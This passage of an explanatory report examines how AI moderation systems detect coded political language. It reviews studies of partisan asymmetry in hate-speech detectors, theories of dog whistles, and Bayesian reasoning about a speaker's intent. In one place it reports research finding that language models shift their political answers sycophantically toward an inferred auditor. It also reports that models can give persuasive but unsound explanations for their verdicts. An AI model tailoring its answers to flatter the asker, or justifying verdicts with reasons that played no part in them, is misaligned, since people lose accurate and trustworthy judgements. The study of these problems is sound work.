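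Agreement with human raters doesn't fully rule out political bias either. GPT-4o's ratings of 250 transcript segments correlated at 0.92 with those of three research assistants, but Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the assistants might share the model's liberal bias. Their finding that MSNBC moved 11.8 points to the left after the 2016 election is more reliable, because a constant error in the midpoint wouldn't affect the measured change. An audit of coded-language detection should likewise use several models, but it still needs labels from raters on both the left and the right.

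### Results for each term

An overall error rate can hide a problem with a single lexicon entry. Suppose that 300 of Group B's 495 false alarms came from people using "welfare reform" as the name of a law. Removing that entry would cut Group B's false positive rate from 5 percent to 2 percent, showing that the apparent bias against the group came from one badly chosen term.

Equal totals can be misleading too. A detector might wrongly flag "law and order" on the right as often as "From the River to the Sea" on the left. The overall error rates would match, but users on both sides would have good reason to complain. An audit should therefore list correct flags, false alarms and missed codes for each entry, separately for each side's speakers and under each side's labels. For rare terms it should give only the counts, because a percentage based on three posts means little.

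## What the tests have found about political asymmetry

Several research teams have tested hate speech and toxicity detectors for political asymmetry, but there seems to be no published comparison of how often a system misses or wrongly flags left-wing and right-wing dog whistles. Garg and colleagues surveyed work on bias in toxic speech detection in 2021 and found that researchers had studied race and gender but had barely started on political affiliation. Researchers have since made progress on political bias in hate speech detection, but mostly not in the detection of coded language.

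Two of the dog whistle studies come close to testing for political asymmetry. Mendelsohn and colleagues found GPT-3 much worse at recognising transphobic dog whistles than racist ones, but that compares two groups of targets, not two political sides. Kruk and colleagues recorded the politics of the people who judged their 100 sentences (24 liberals, 22 conservatives and 12 moderates). They thought politics probably affects which codes a person can read, but had too few people to test it.

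For everything else we have to rely on tests of open hostility, which apply only partly to coded language. Their examples usually name the target, as in "All liberals are evil", whereas a dog whistle usually avoids naming anyone. A model that treats the parties' names equally may also still recognize one party's codes better than the other's. But these tests can show whether a model has a political tilt, which a code detector built on that model would probably share.

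### The same insult aimed at different groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They built each hostile sentence from "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society", and usually a phrase urging people to act against the group. Seventeen of the groups were ideological. Every group got the same 7,668 hostile sentences, so any difference in scores between groups must come from the group's name. Harmless sentences added for comparison brought the total to more than 1.3 million.

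Seven systems scored each sentence from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores for hostile sentences about "woke people", about Christians and about all 125 groups. For three systems, the paper's text gives only the range of the overall averages.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | not given | 0.797 |
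| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.583 to 0.714 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.583 to 0.714 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.569 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.583 to 0.714 |

The services' scores for "woke people" ranged from 0.417 to 0.943, but much of that spread reflects how strict each service is overall. Mistral's score for the group equaled its average for all groups, and Perspective's was within 0.01 of its own average. OpenAI's moderation service was the outlier, with a score for "woke people" at least 0.17 below its overall average and 0.40 below its score for Christians.

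That may simply reflect OpenAI's policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, quote the company's definition of hate, which lists race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste, but not politics. The other systems seem to make a similar but weaker distinction. Across all seven, hostile sentences about ideological groups averaged 0.557, compared with 0.737 for religious groups and 0.822 for groups defined by sexual orientation. A rule like this is neutral between parties on paper but may not be in effect, because some religious and ethnic groups vote heavily one way.

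Liberals, conservatives, Democrats and Republicans were all among the 125 groups, but the written results give no hostility scores for any of them, so they lack the comparison most partisans would want. They also give no score for "MAGAs", the closest thing on the list to a right-wing counterpart of "woke people".

A lower score doesn't always mean fewer flags. The language models also gave a yes-or-no verdict, and the score at which that verdict changed from no to yes varied by group. For Mistral Large, it was around 0.4 for woke people and Christians, around 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people, though the last figure is uncertain because the model often refused to score sentences with slurs. OpenAI's moderation service seemed to use a fixed cut-off of about 0.40, almost the same as its average score for woke people.

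Prompt wording probably doesn't explain why the systems disagree. In a trial with ten different prompts, each of the four general language models gave consistent scores (alpha above 0.9). But the researchers had no human ratings to compare the scores with, so they could show that the systems disagree but not which is wrong. They are now collecting such ratings, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. They also acknowledge that sentences built from templates can't reproduce coded language.

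### Harmless sentences about political groups

Fasching and Lelkes wrote 318,750 positive sentences, such as "All [group] are great people", and 60,000 neutral ones. On positive sentences without slurs, most systems' scores averaged below 0.02, but those from Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. The written results give no separate figures for the neutral sentences.

Mistral's service gave praise for Republicans an average score above 0.1, which a Republican could fairly cite as a false alarm. But praise for blind people and white-collar workers also scored above 0.1, and the average across all groups was about 0.1. Without a figure for Democrats, we can't tell from these scores whether the service has a partisan bias.

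The evidence of a gap is better at the extremes. Mistral's service gave praise for "alt-right members" an average score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave it 0.000. Praise for "commies" averaged below 0.035 across all seven systems, so Mistral's average for it could not have been much above 0.24, even if the other six had scored it at zero. Mistral's service therefore scored praise for the alt-right far more severely than praise for communists, although "commies" is a term of abuse and "alt-right members" isn't. Whether that is bias depends on whether the two groups deserve the same treatment. Many people would say that white nationalism is central to the alt-right, while "communist" covers everyone from Stalinists to peaceful academics. Others would point to the death toll of communist governments.

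*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* compares the two American parties more cleanly. The researchers took 5,000 harmless comments from news sites and introduced each with a short statement that someone had made the comment in a discussion. They changed the introduction to mention Democrats or Republicans and counted how many more comments a model flagged than with a neutral version. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

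| Model | Extra false alarms, Democrats | Extra false alarms, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 53 |

All three models lean the same way. GPT-4 Turbo's eight comments may be due to chance, and even GPT-3.5's 58 are only about 1 percent of the total, but 1 percent would still be noticeable on a platform that handles millions of posts a day.

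It is much less clear which side would have reason to complain. A model may flag a comment in a discussion of Republicans because it resembles an attack on them, in which case the error favors Republicans over their critics. Or it may flag the comment because it resembles something a rude Republican would write. The introduction has a slot for the commenter as well as the topic, so the experiment may mix these two cases.

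### Models told to take a side

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* used persona prompts to give models political positions. The researchers had each model answer a 62-question political test as each of 200,000 invented personas, then kept the 400 most extreme personas per model. The paper reports that the personas had almost no effect on accuracy on 10,000 posts about ethnic, religious and other identity groups. Qwen2.5-32B was right 80.8 percent of the time without a persona and 81.3 percent on average with one. The two Llama models gained 1.3 and 0.3 points.

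Accuracy stayed steady across personas, but the balance between missed hateful posts and false alarms changed. Llama 3.1 70B found 83.5 percent of the hateful posts when given libertarian-left personas and 73.8 percent when given authoritarian-right ones. The published precision figures imply that it also wrongly flagged more harmless posts with the left personas, about 24 percent compared with 20 percent.

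A second test used 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. Annotators had labelled all of them hateful, so any post a model didn't flag was a miss. The results are odds ratios, which are the odds that a left persona flagged a post divided by the odds that a right persona did. A ratio above 1 means the left personas were more likely to flag a post.

| Target of the attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
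|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Only the two larger models favoured the persona's own side. Llama 3.1 70B with left personas caught 69.6 percent of attacks on liberals and 53.9 percent of attacks on conservatives. With right personas, it caught 51.0 and 61.6 percent, respectively.

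Political posts also divided the personas far more than identity-group posts did. At least one persona dissented on 96 percent of the political posts, compared with 42 percent of the identity-group posts. A single dissent is easy to get when hundreds of extremist personas vote, but the same threshold applied to both sets of posts.

These odds ratios compare left personas with right ones, not with a model that has no persona, so they don't show whether an ordinary moderation prompt behaves more like a left persona or a right one. The political test also used only hateful posts, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

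### Errors that depend on who is speaking

The oldest evidence that errors vary by speaker concerns dialect. *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification* (Wich, Bauer and Groh, 2020) summarises two 2019 studies that found bias against African American English in widely used hate speech datasets. Thomas Davidson's team found that the dialect was overrepresented among posts labelled abusive. Maarten Sap's team found that annotators were insensitive to the dialect, and suggested telling them which dialect a post was in, which can reduce the bias.

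A detector that wrongly flags the ordinary dialect of Black Americans will wrongly flag more Democrats, because Black Americans vote overwhelmingly for Democrats. This is true even if the detector has no other political tilt. An audit that compared only the names of parties would miss the effect.

Chance and Chang tested a harder version of the problem with reclaimed slurs. A Black writer may use the N-word as a friendly term and a racist may use it as an insult, so the word alone doesn't show which is meant, much as with a dog whistle. They tested four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective on 300 posts, 100 each for the N-word, a slur for gay people and a slur for women. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post.

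Hardly any of the systems did well. With the three slurs combined, kappa between the systems and the human majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the N-word alone, nearly every value was negative, and the highest was 0.04. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have beaten every system except GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model, which beat it only when the prompt included extra definitions. Chance and Chang report that WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

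The comparison was somewhat unfair to the machines. The annotators answered on the assumption that the writer belonged to the group, which is most of what a reader needs to know. Llama Guard 3 returns only a safety verdict with a hazard category, so the researchers counted "unsafe" as "derogatory". WildGuard is meant for checking requests to chatbots, not social media posts. These mismatches probably lowered all the scores, but they applied to all three slurs, so they don't easily explain why the scores were worst for the N-word.

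Changing the policy helped somewhat. When the researchers specified in the policy that reclaimed language was not a violation, the F1 of Google's ShieldGemma for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The system mostly became more lenient, which reduces false alarms but risks missing more violations.

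Some evidence suggests that models can handle the language of traditional parties better than that of others, on both the left and the right. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Lerner and Yvon had language models translate speeches from the European Parliament. The models translated speeches by the traditional parties of left and right better than those by the radical left, the far right and the Greens. Translation is only loosely related to moderation, but people on the political fringes coin many coded terms, so a model that handles mainstream language best could miss coded terms from both the far left and the far right.

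*F*** You Biden* found that Republicans' posts on X scored as more toxic than Democrats', while Democrats' posts drew more toxic replies. Republican accounts sent 756,671 replies to Democratic posts, nearly three times as many as Democratic accounts sent to Republican posts, mostly because many more Republican accounts took part. Republicans could complain that the software scores them as ruder, and Democrats that they get more of the abuse. But the differences in toxicity were small or negligible, and the party labels were rough. In a hand-checked sample, about 23 percent of the posts that the study's classifier assigned to Democrats weren't theirs.

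### Training on partisan text

Two experiments tested how changing the training data affected the errors. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) took RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and trained versions of it further on left-wing or right-wing text from news sites and Reddit, after removing anything that looked hateful. They then trained each version to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples.

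Most versions of RoBERTa moved only slightly on a test of political views. The one trained on left-wing Reddit moved most, from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale that runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). As hate speech detectors, the versions had similar overall scores but differed significantly in how well they detected attacks on different identity groups. Only the partisan text differed between versions, so Feng and colleagues have good evidence that such text, even unlabelled, can make a detector's errors uneven across target groups. RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, and the size of the effect may be quite different in a modern model.

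Wich and colleagues started with 5,147 offensive German tweets and 10,420 harmless ones, then replaced the harmless ones with tweets from radical left networks, radical right networks or a neutral sample. They labelled all the new tweets harmless without using partisan annotators, reasoning that members of a network would have reported anything they considered hateful. F1 was 84.8 percent with the neutral tweets, 83.1 percent with the left-wing ones and 78.7 percent with the right-wing ones.

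The right-wing classifier may have scored lower because its test was harder, since the harmless tweets differed between classifiers in the test data as well as the training data. Wich and colleagues also point out that the offensive tweets may have contained more right-wing hate speech, which would make harmless right-wing tweets harder to tell apart from the offensive ones. Some of the tweets from radical networks that were treated as harmless were presumably not harmless.

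The radical right uses the German word "Gutmensch" (literally "good person", meaning a do-gooder) to mock its opponents. The neutral and left-wing classifiers gave a tweet about "Gutmenschen" a 53 and 54 percent probability of being offensive, while the right-wing classifier gave it 9 percent. The word was more common in the right-wing tweets, where every use counted as harmless.

The left-wing classifier made the opposite mistake. It gave a 96 percent probability of offence to a tweet saying that Angela Merkel would have been history long ago if Germans could elect their chancellor directly. The neutral classifier gave 35 percent and the right-wing one 10 percent. One reason was that the German word for "chancellor" never appeared in the left-wing tweets, so the classifier had seen it only in offensive tweets. The researchers picked these examples from the classifiers' errors, so they show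 how such mistakes happen but not how often. The mechanism is a concern for anyone building a code detector, because a community's codes look like normal vocabulary in its own writing, and a system trained to treat that writing as harmless will learn to let the codes through.

### What newer models say about politics

Commercial models seem to have learned from text that leans left. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* cites a 2025 study by Ceron and colleagues, who ran a left-right classifier over English training data and found a left-leaning majority. The models' answers to political questionnaires also lean left. *POW* (2025) reports that the researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political tests in 2023 and got left-leaning results on 14. A year later, Rozado found 23 of 24 models left of centre.

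*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* tested six more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six still came out left of centre by default. Each was closer to Democrats on 75 to 82 percent of the survey questions that strongly divided the parties. The models shifted eight times as far to the right for a conservative asker as they did to the left for a liberal one.

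Tests of moderation lag behind newer models, as most of the language models in the studies above date from 2024 or earlier. A detector's errors also have to be measured directly, because a left-leaning answer about taxes doesn't reveal how a model will classify a post. In the experiment with the two parties' names, mentioning Republicans caused more false alarms, which could equally mean that the models were too quick to defend them. One might instead expect a left-leaning model to behave like a mild left persona and miss more attacks on conservatives.

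### Which explanation fits?

People usually attribute political asymmetry to the training data, the policy, the annotators or real differences in how each side writes. The studies differ in which of these explanations they can test and which errors they measure.

| Study | Errors by speaker or target | Kind of error | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasching and Lelkes | Target | Low scores for hostility, high scores for praise | Rules out real differences in writing |
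| *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* | Target, perhaps speaker | False alarms | Rules out real differences in writing |
| *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* | Target | Misses | The effect of instructions |
| Chance and Chang | Speaker | Mostly false alarms | The effect of policy wording, in some systems |
| Feng and colleagues | Target | Performance for each group | The effect of unlabelled training text |
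| Wich and colleagues | Neither | Both, combined in F1 | The effect of harmless examples, roughly |

Real differences in writing are the easiest explanation to rule out in an experiment, because a swap test changes only the group's name, but they are the hardest to rule out on a platform. Cao and colleagues found that the gap in toxicity between left-leaning and right-leaning election posts was largest for harassment and violence, while scores for hate were fairly similar. As with the immigration posts, the scores alone can't show how much of the gap comes from false alarms.

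Persona prompts reversed the direction of the asymmetry in two models without any change to their training, so instructions alone can cause an asymmetry. They may not be the cause in a given product. OpenAI's moderation service may have scored hostility to "woke people" so low because its written policy leaves out politics, or because its training examples contained few attacks on political groups. Outsiders can't change the policy or the training examples to find out which.

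The best evidence about annotators' influence is still the separate models that Pofcher and colleagues trained on each party's labels. Nobody has published a similar experiment on a commercial moderation system, where the annotators and their politics are usually unknown. The annotators' influence is also hard to separate from that of the policy, because they work from written guidelines and careful annotators will reproduce a lopsided rule in their labels.

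Experiments that varied one factor at a time have shown that partisan text and partisan instructions can each make a detector's errors politically uneven. No one knows how much either contributes to the asymmetry of any detector now in use.

With coded language, errors may also be uneven because a model knows one side's codes better, an explanation that none of these designs covers. A fairly cheap experiment could test this by giving a model coded and innocent uses of left-wing and right-wing terms, first on their own and then with the covert meaning in the prompt, as Kruk and colleagues did for their dataset. If the gap in recall closed once the model had the meanings, missing knowledge would be the cause, and a better lexicon would fix most of it. If the gap remained, or if the model began to raise more false alarms on one side's innocent uses, the problem would be how the model applies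 what it knows.

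## Judging what the author meant

In 2014 Paul Ryan, a Republican member of Congress, spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular, of men not working". Barbara Lee, a Democratic colleague, said that "inner city" and "culture" were code words for "black". Ryan replied that the remark had nothing to do with race and he was talking about family breakdown and poverty, including rural poverty.

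A speaker could have used exactly the same words to mean what Lee heard or only what Ryan said afterwards. A detector given only the words has to score both cases the same, however well it recognises the codes. At best, it can estimate how often people who say such things mean them as a code. Judging what a particular speaker meant requires evidence about that speaker. Philosophers and linguists disagree about how codes work, which affects what evidence is worth looking for.

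### Is the hidden meaning in the word?

The philosopher Jason Stanley thinks the news media paired the word "welfare" with pictures of Black people so often that the idea that Black people are lazy became part of what the word conveys. If he is right, a detector could rely mostly on keyword search, because every use of the word would carry the insult, whoever said it.

Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, argues that code words have no hidden meaning. "John stopped smoking. He never smoked at all" is a contradiction because "stopped" commits the speaker to John's having smoked. If "inner city" carried a message about race in the same way, it would be a contradiction to say that food stamps help many inner-city families, most of whom are white. That statement may be false, but it isn't contradictory.

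On Khoo's account, hearers supply the missing part themselves:

1. A politician says that food stamps mainly benefit people in the inner city.
2. A hearer already believes that most people in the inner city are poor and Black.
3. The hearer concludes that food stamps mainly benefit poor Black people.

The politician doesn't have to share the belief in step 2, or even know that anyone holds it. Listeners who then oppose food stamps out of prejudice can tell others, and themselves, that they object only to the spending.

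Khoo relies on an experiment by the political scientist Ismail White. Participants read a news story in which a congressman defended food stamps. Different versions referred to African American families, inner-city families, poor families or American families in general. White participants' racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition only in the inner-city version. Among white participants who read that version, the most prejudiced were less than half as supportive of more spending as the least prejudiced. Khoo explains the weaker effect of "African American" by arguing that open mention of race leaves people without a respectable excuse for a prejudiced judgement.

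The experiment is good evidence that a phrase can affect hearers in this way. It can't help with intent, since White invented the congressman.

Khoo concedes that "inner city" might instead work by association, bringing race to mind without any inference. A test would be to have the congressman criticise colleagues for using the phrase to scare voters. If it works by association, quoting it should stir up the same prejudice. A system designed to predict a post's effect on readers would then have to flag some posts that criticise the phrase too.

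In *Signaling without Saying*, Henderson and McCready treat dog whistles mainly as conveying social meaning, the kind of information about a speaker that an accent or a choice of slang gives. Mendelsohn and colleagues use an earlier version of this account to explain how the in-group works out the covert meaning of "cosmopolitan" by combining the literal message with what the wording reveals about the speaker.

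A detector based on Henderson and McCready's account would look for other signs of the identity a speaker is projecting, such as symbols in a profile or phrases from the same movement. One based on Khoo's would need surveys of what different audiences believe about the inner city. It could predict how each audience would take Ryan's remark, but not what he meant by it.

Each account is probably right about some codes. The antifascist code 161 signals an identity and doesn't name a topic that hearers could hold stereotypes about. "Inner city" names an ordinary topic with many stereotypes attached to it, and people from every political group use the phrase.

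### People who repeat a code without knowing it

Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, sorts dog whistles by whether the speaker intends the effect and whether the target audience notices the message. Saul calls a dog whistle overt if the target audience recognises it but other people don't, and covert if it works on people who don't notice it.

| | Overt | Covert |
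|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | George W. Bush condemns the *Dred Scott* decision | The Bush campaign's Willie Horton advertisement in 1988 |
| **Unintentional** | A rival copies the line without knowing why Bush used it | Reporters replay the advertisement |

In *Dred Scott*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1857 that no Black person could be an American citizen. Bush's opposition to the ruling puzzled most listeners, since hardly anyone defends it. But opponents of abortion often compare it with *Roe v. Wade*, so they could hear his remark as a promise about abortion. Saul imagines a left-wing candidate who doesn't know about this comparison and worries about seeming soft on slavery. The candidate starts denouncing *Dred Scott* too, and accidentally signals opposition to abortion.

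The Horton advertisement ran only briefly and in a small area, but news programmes showed it repeatedly in items about crime and negative campaigning. Much of its audience therefore saw it because of journalists who, as far as anyone knows, did not want to stir up racial feeling. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles".

On social media, anyone who shares a post or picks up a phrase from a friend can be an amplifier. Once a code has spread widely, amplifiers who don't know what it means may well outnumber the people who do. A detector can therefore correctly identify a post as spreading a code but wrongly attribute the covert meaning to the post's author.

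Saul holds that people who repeat a dog whistle aren't responsible for the original but are accountable for the effects of their own speech. That seems too harsh on people who had no reason to suspect a second meaning. Holding them accountable is fairer once someone has explained the code to them, and what they do next is better evidence of their intentions than their first use was.

The covert category can also become too broad. Saul argues that "government spending" has become a covert racial dog whistle, citing a 2002 experiment by Nicholas Valentino and colleagues. Some participants watched an advertisement for Bush that attacked Democrats for wasteful spending and showed neutral pictures, such as medical files. Racial resentment influenced their choice of candidate more than it did among people who watched a non-political advertisement.

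But the advertisement also discussed taxes, health care and the two parties, so the comparison can't show that the phrase "government spending" was responsible. Even if it was, an expression is a code only if someone recognises its second meaning, and nobody in this example does. A detector that flagged "government spending" would flag many ordinary speeches about the budget. Researchers can look for covert effects by experimenting on audiences, but they won't find them by reading posts.

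### When hearers accept a denial

Mazzarella (2021) argues in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!* that a denial makes hearers reconstruct the context in which they interpreted the original remark. They may accept the innocent meaning if it fits a believable context.

Psychologists tested part of this idea with 387 people, who each read a story in which someone implied a promise and broke it. In one story, a bartender says he will finish a cocktail and change the keg. A colleague takes him to mean that he will do them in that order, which matters more if many customers are waiting. The researchers varied how strongly the context supported the implied promise, and whether the promise came from the usual sense of a word (such as "and" for "and then") or only from the situation. In half of the conditions, the speaker then denied having made the promise.

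Adding up the published regression coefficients gives the effect of a denial on blame in each kind of story, in standard deviations:

| | Implied by the usual sense of a word | Implied only by the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong context | +0.40 | −0.13 |
| Weak context | −0.07 | −0.60 |

A denial clearly helped only when the context was weak and the promise came from the situation alone. When the promise was hardest to miss, denying it seems to have made matters worse. The stories were about everyday promises, and the model explained only 8 percent of the variation in blame, so the results apply to politics only by analogy. For most outsiders, though, a good dog whistle resembles the first case, where the meaning is easiest to deny.

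Two other experiments found that different factors affected how much people blamed a speaker and what they thought the speaker meant. In the first, 507 people read about a speaker whose answer had misled a listener. The odds of a harsher blame rating were 1.9 times as high when the speaker had something to gain, but a denial made no detectable difference. In the second, with 752 people, a denial made participants more willing to accept that the speaker had meant something else, but the speaker's motive made no detectable difference.

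The researchers suspect that some people accepted the denial because they couldn't have proved the speaker wrong. Careful wording therefore matters when collecting labels on intent, because annotators may rely on different evidence to answer "What did the author mean?" and "Is the author to blame?"

A denial can also work when nobody believes it. In MIT's *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, an employee named Linda looks pointedly at a colleague who has leaked information and says nobody at the firm would ever dream of leaking. If challenged, she can claim she was making a general comment.

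Khoo describes a case from the 2008 presidential election, in which Barack Obama predicted that Republicans would stress that he "doesn't look like all those other presidents on the dollar bills". John McCain's campaign accused him of painting McCain as a racist. Obama's campaign answered that he had been referring to his status as a young newcomer to Washington. Few listeners are likely to have thought of his age first, but nobody could quote him mentioning race.

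In another experiment, people found a denial more plausible if the speaker offered a plausible alternative meaning. Hawley did this by appealing to Martha Nussbaum, and his appeal was easy to check because he had already quoted her in the speech.

### From a phrase to a probability

A single phrase can be strong evidence about its user and still leave them probably innocent. Suppose that 2 percent of posters belong to an in-group, and that members are 20 times as likely as other people to use a certain phrase. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who uses it is a member:

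odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A prior probability of 2 percent gives odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0204. The evidence is 20 times as common among members as among non-members, and multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio raises them to about 0.408, a probability of 0.408 ÷ 1.408, or 29 percent. A second, independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 4.08 and the probability to 80 percent.

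The next table shows the same calculation for 10,000 posters. It assumes that 40 percent of members and 2 percent of other people use the phrase, and that 60 percent of members and 6 percent of other people show the second clue.

| Posters | Members | Others | Share who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Used the phrase | 80 | 196 | 29% |
| Also showed an independent second clue | 48 | 12 | 80% |
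| Also showed a correlated second clue | 48 | 78 | 38% |

In the last row, the second clue is a phrase from the same meme. It is used by 6 percent of outsiders, but among outsiders who have used the first phrase the figure is 40 percent, because they picked up both phrases together. Among people who have used the first phrase, the second is 1.5 times as common in members as in outsiders. A system that treated the clues as independent would report an 80 percent chance that the author is a member, when the correct figure is 38 percent. Counting five posts of the same phrase as five separate clues would be a worse mistake.

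The probability also depends heavily on where the phrase is posted. On a forum where 20 percent of users are members, someone who uses the phrase once has an 83 percent chance of being a member, compared with 4 percent on a forum where 0.2 percent are. If the phrase spreads, so that members are only three times as likely as outsiders to use it, the original 29 percent falls to 6 percent.

These ratios have to come from data on who uses a phrase. The sensitivity and specificity in *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* instead describe who recognises a covert meaning. Many people who know an old hymn never quote it, so the recognition rates for "wonder-working power" don't show how likely its users are to be Pentecostals.

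Even knowing for certain that someone belongs to the in-group doesn't settle what they meant by a particular sentence. An antisemite who mentions "the Federal Reserve" may only be complaining about interest rates. If members mean a phrase as a code half the time they use it and outsiders never do, there is a 40 percent chance that a poster who is 80 percent likely to be a member meant it as a code.

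### Evidence from outside the text

The best evidence of intent comes from people who admit to a plan. Saul quotes an interview with Lee Atwater, a Republican strategist, who described how politicians moved from a racial slur in 1954 to "forced busing" and "states' rights" by 1968. The 4chan users behind Operation Google published their whole list of code words. Such admissions show that some people used the words as codes, but not that a later speaker who opposed busing had the same purpose.

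Posting history is most useful when it shows how the author has used the phrase before. Someone who has written "gas the skypes" has made clear what they mean by "skypes", so a later post of theirs using the word deserves suspicion. Having used several other codes from the same list is weaker evidence, for the reasons given in the correlated example. Following a politician who once used the phrase is very weak evidence.

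A speaker's choice of audience can also help show what they meant. If a politician uses an odd phrase only in front of groups that know its second meaning, chance is a less likely explanation. Chance is also less likely if the remark has no point for everyone else, like Bush's stand against *Dred Scott*. But Saul's imaginary rival would make the same remark to the same audience simply by copying it.

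Replies to a post mostly show how readers understood it. A white supremacist who cheers a post may have misread it, or may be trying to embarrass its author. The author's answer to those replies is better evidence of intent, particularly if the author accepts or explicitly rejects the covert meaning.

A post's date sometimes shows that its author meant a word literally. A complaint about "Skype" from 2015 can't belong to a campaign that began in September 2016, but a complaint made after that could be literal or coded.

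The tests described so far offer only indirect evidence of whether models judge intent better with this information. Sample posts helped most models recognise extremists' vocabulary but also caused more false alarms, and some of the tweets in the antisemitism study were impossible to label correctly from the text alone. Context can therefore provide information that the text lacks, but a model may use it as a shortcut.

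Neither study compared a model's classifications with what an author was known to have meant. A direct test would pair posts whose authors had revealed their meaning, in leaked messages or public admissions, with innocent posts containing the same phrases. Researchers could then give the model the posting history, audience, replies and date one at a time and count the false alarms after each addition.

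### When party becomes the evidence

The same arithmetic that makes an author's history useful can also make their politics count against them. Suppose 4 percent of one party's supporters and 1 percent of the other's belong to the in-group, and that in both parties, in-group members are 20 times as likely as other supporters to use the phrase. Someone who uses it once then has a 45 percent probability of belonging to the in-group if they support the first party, and 17 percent if they support the second. A system that flagged anyone above 30 percent would flag everyone in the first party who used the phrase once, but nobody in the second.

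More than half of the people flagged in the first party would be outside the group that uses the code, and the system would miss every member of that group in the second party. A test that swapped the names of groups in the text would not detect this difference, because it comes from information about the author.

Leaving party membership out of the data doesn't fully solve this. Language models can guess people's politics partly from everyday words, so a long posting history may still reveal a person's party. An auditor should therefore attach the same post to histories from different political sides and compare the verdicts.

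A stricter rule would admit only evidence of how the author has used the phrase, or phrases that openly mean the same thing. Detectors would then miss some coded language, because a person's party and friendships do help predict what they mean. But people would not be judged by what others in their party say. They could also dispute the evidence by explaining an old post, whereas they can say little about the behaviour of strangers who vote the same way.

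### Can an accusation be refuted?

A 2023 essay in Quillette complains that accusations of dog-whistling have become routine and come mostly from people to the left of those they accuse. It cites headlines rather than a count, and one is about a backlash against a British Labour Party tweet about Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister.

A more serious objection is that nobody can refute an accusation of dog-whistling, because a dog-whistler would deny it too. If critics count a denial as proof, just as they would an admission, the accusation is worthless as evidence of what the speaker meant.

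Bayes' rule shows where that reasoning goes wrong. If 95 percent of guilty speakers and 99 percent of innocent ones deny the charge, a denial multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, which lowers them slightly. A denial could count as confirmation only if innocent people denied the charge less often than guilty ones, which is hard to believe. A denial alone should therefore change almost nobody's mind.

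Other evidence can count against a coded reading, and a critic should be able to name some before making the charge:

- The speaker used the expression before its coded meaning existed.
- Outsiders use it as often as members of the supposed in-group do.
- Members of the in-group don't recognise the second meaning when asked, or show no sign of it in their own conversations.
- The covert meaning makes nonsense of the rest of the passage.
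- The speaker has used the expression consistently in its ordinary sense, including in front of audiences with no interest in the code.
- After learning of the second meaning, the speaker rejects it and chooses clearer words.

The first would rule out intent. The others are matters of degree, and a practised dog-whistler could fake the last. The same list applies to a Republican who says "inner city" and to an activist who chants "From the River to the Sea".

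Khoo instead suggests criticising the remark without accusing the speaker. Lee could have said that people would hear Ryan's comments as being about Black neighbourhoods "whether he intends us to or not". Ryan could not have rebutted that claim by denying the intent, but a pollster could test it by asking a sample of listeners what they took him to mean.

Khoo's approach works well for a critic who wants to discuss the effect of a phrase, but it is less useful to a platform whose rules punish people for what they meant, because it leaves intent open by design.

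### Are a model's reasons evidence?

A language model can give a persuasive explanation for every verdict, whether or not it is sound. GPT-4's answer about "Did you see Kyle?" would have impressed a reviewer who checked only its conclusion, but its explanation cited an irrelevant hand sign.

GPT-4 is old, but a newer model that recognizes every code could still make bad inferences about intent. It might correctly explain that politicians have used "inner city" to refer to Black people, and then conclude that Ryan did so too. Readers can check the history of the phrase, but that history isn't enough to establish what Ryan meant.

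A simple check is to remove the evidence a model cites and run it again. If the model cites a hashtag as evidence of a coded meaning but gives the same verdict without it, the hashtag wasn't necessary to the verdict, though it may still have contributed. Reviewers can also ask the model for the best case for the innocent reading. If that case is as convincing as its case for the coded reading, reviewers shouldn't rely much on either.

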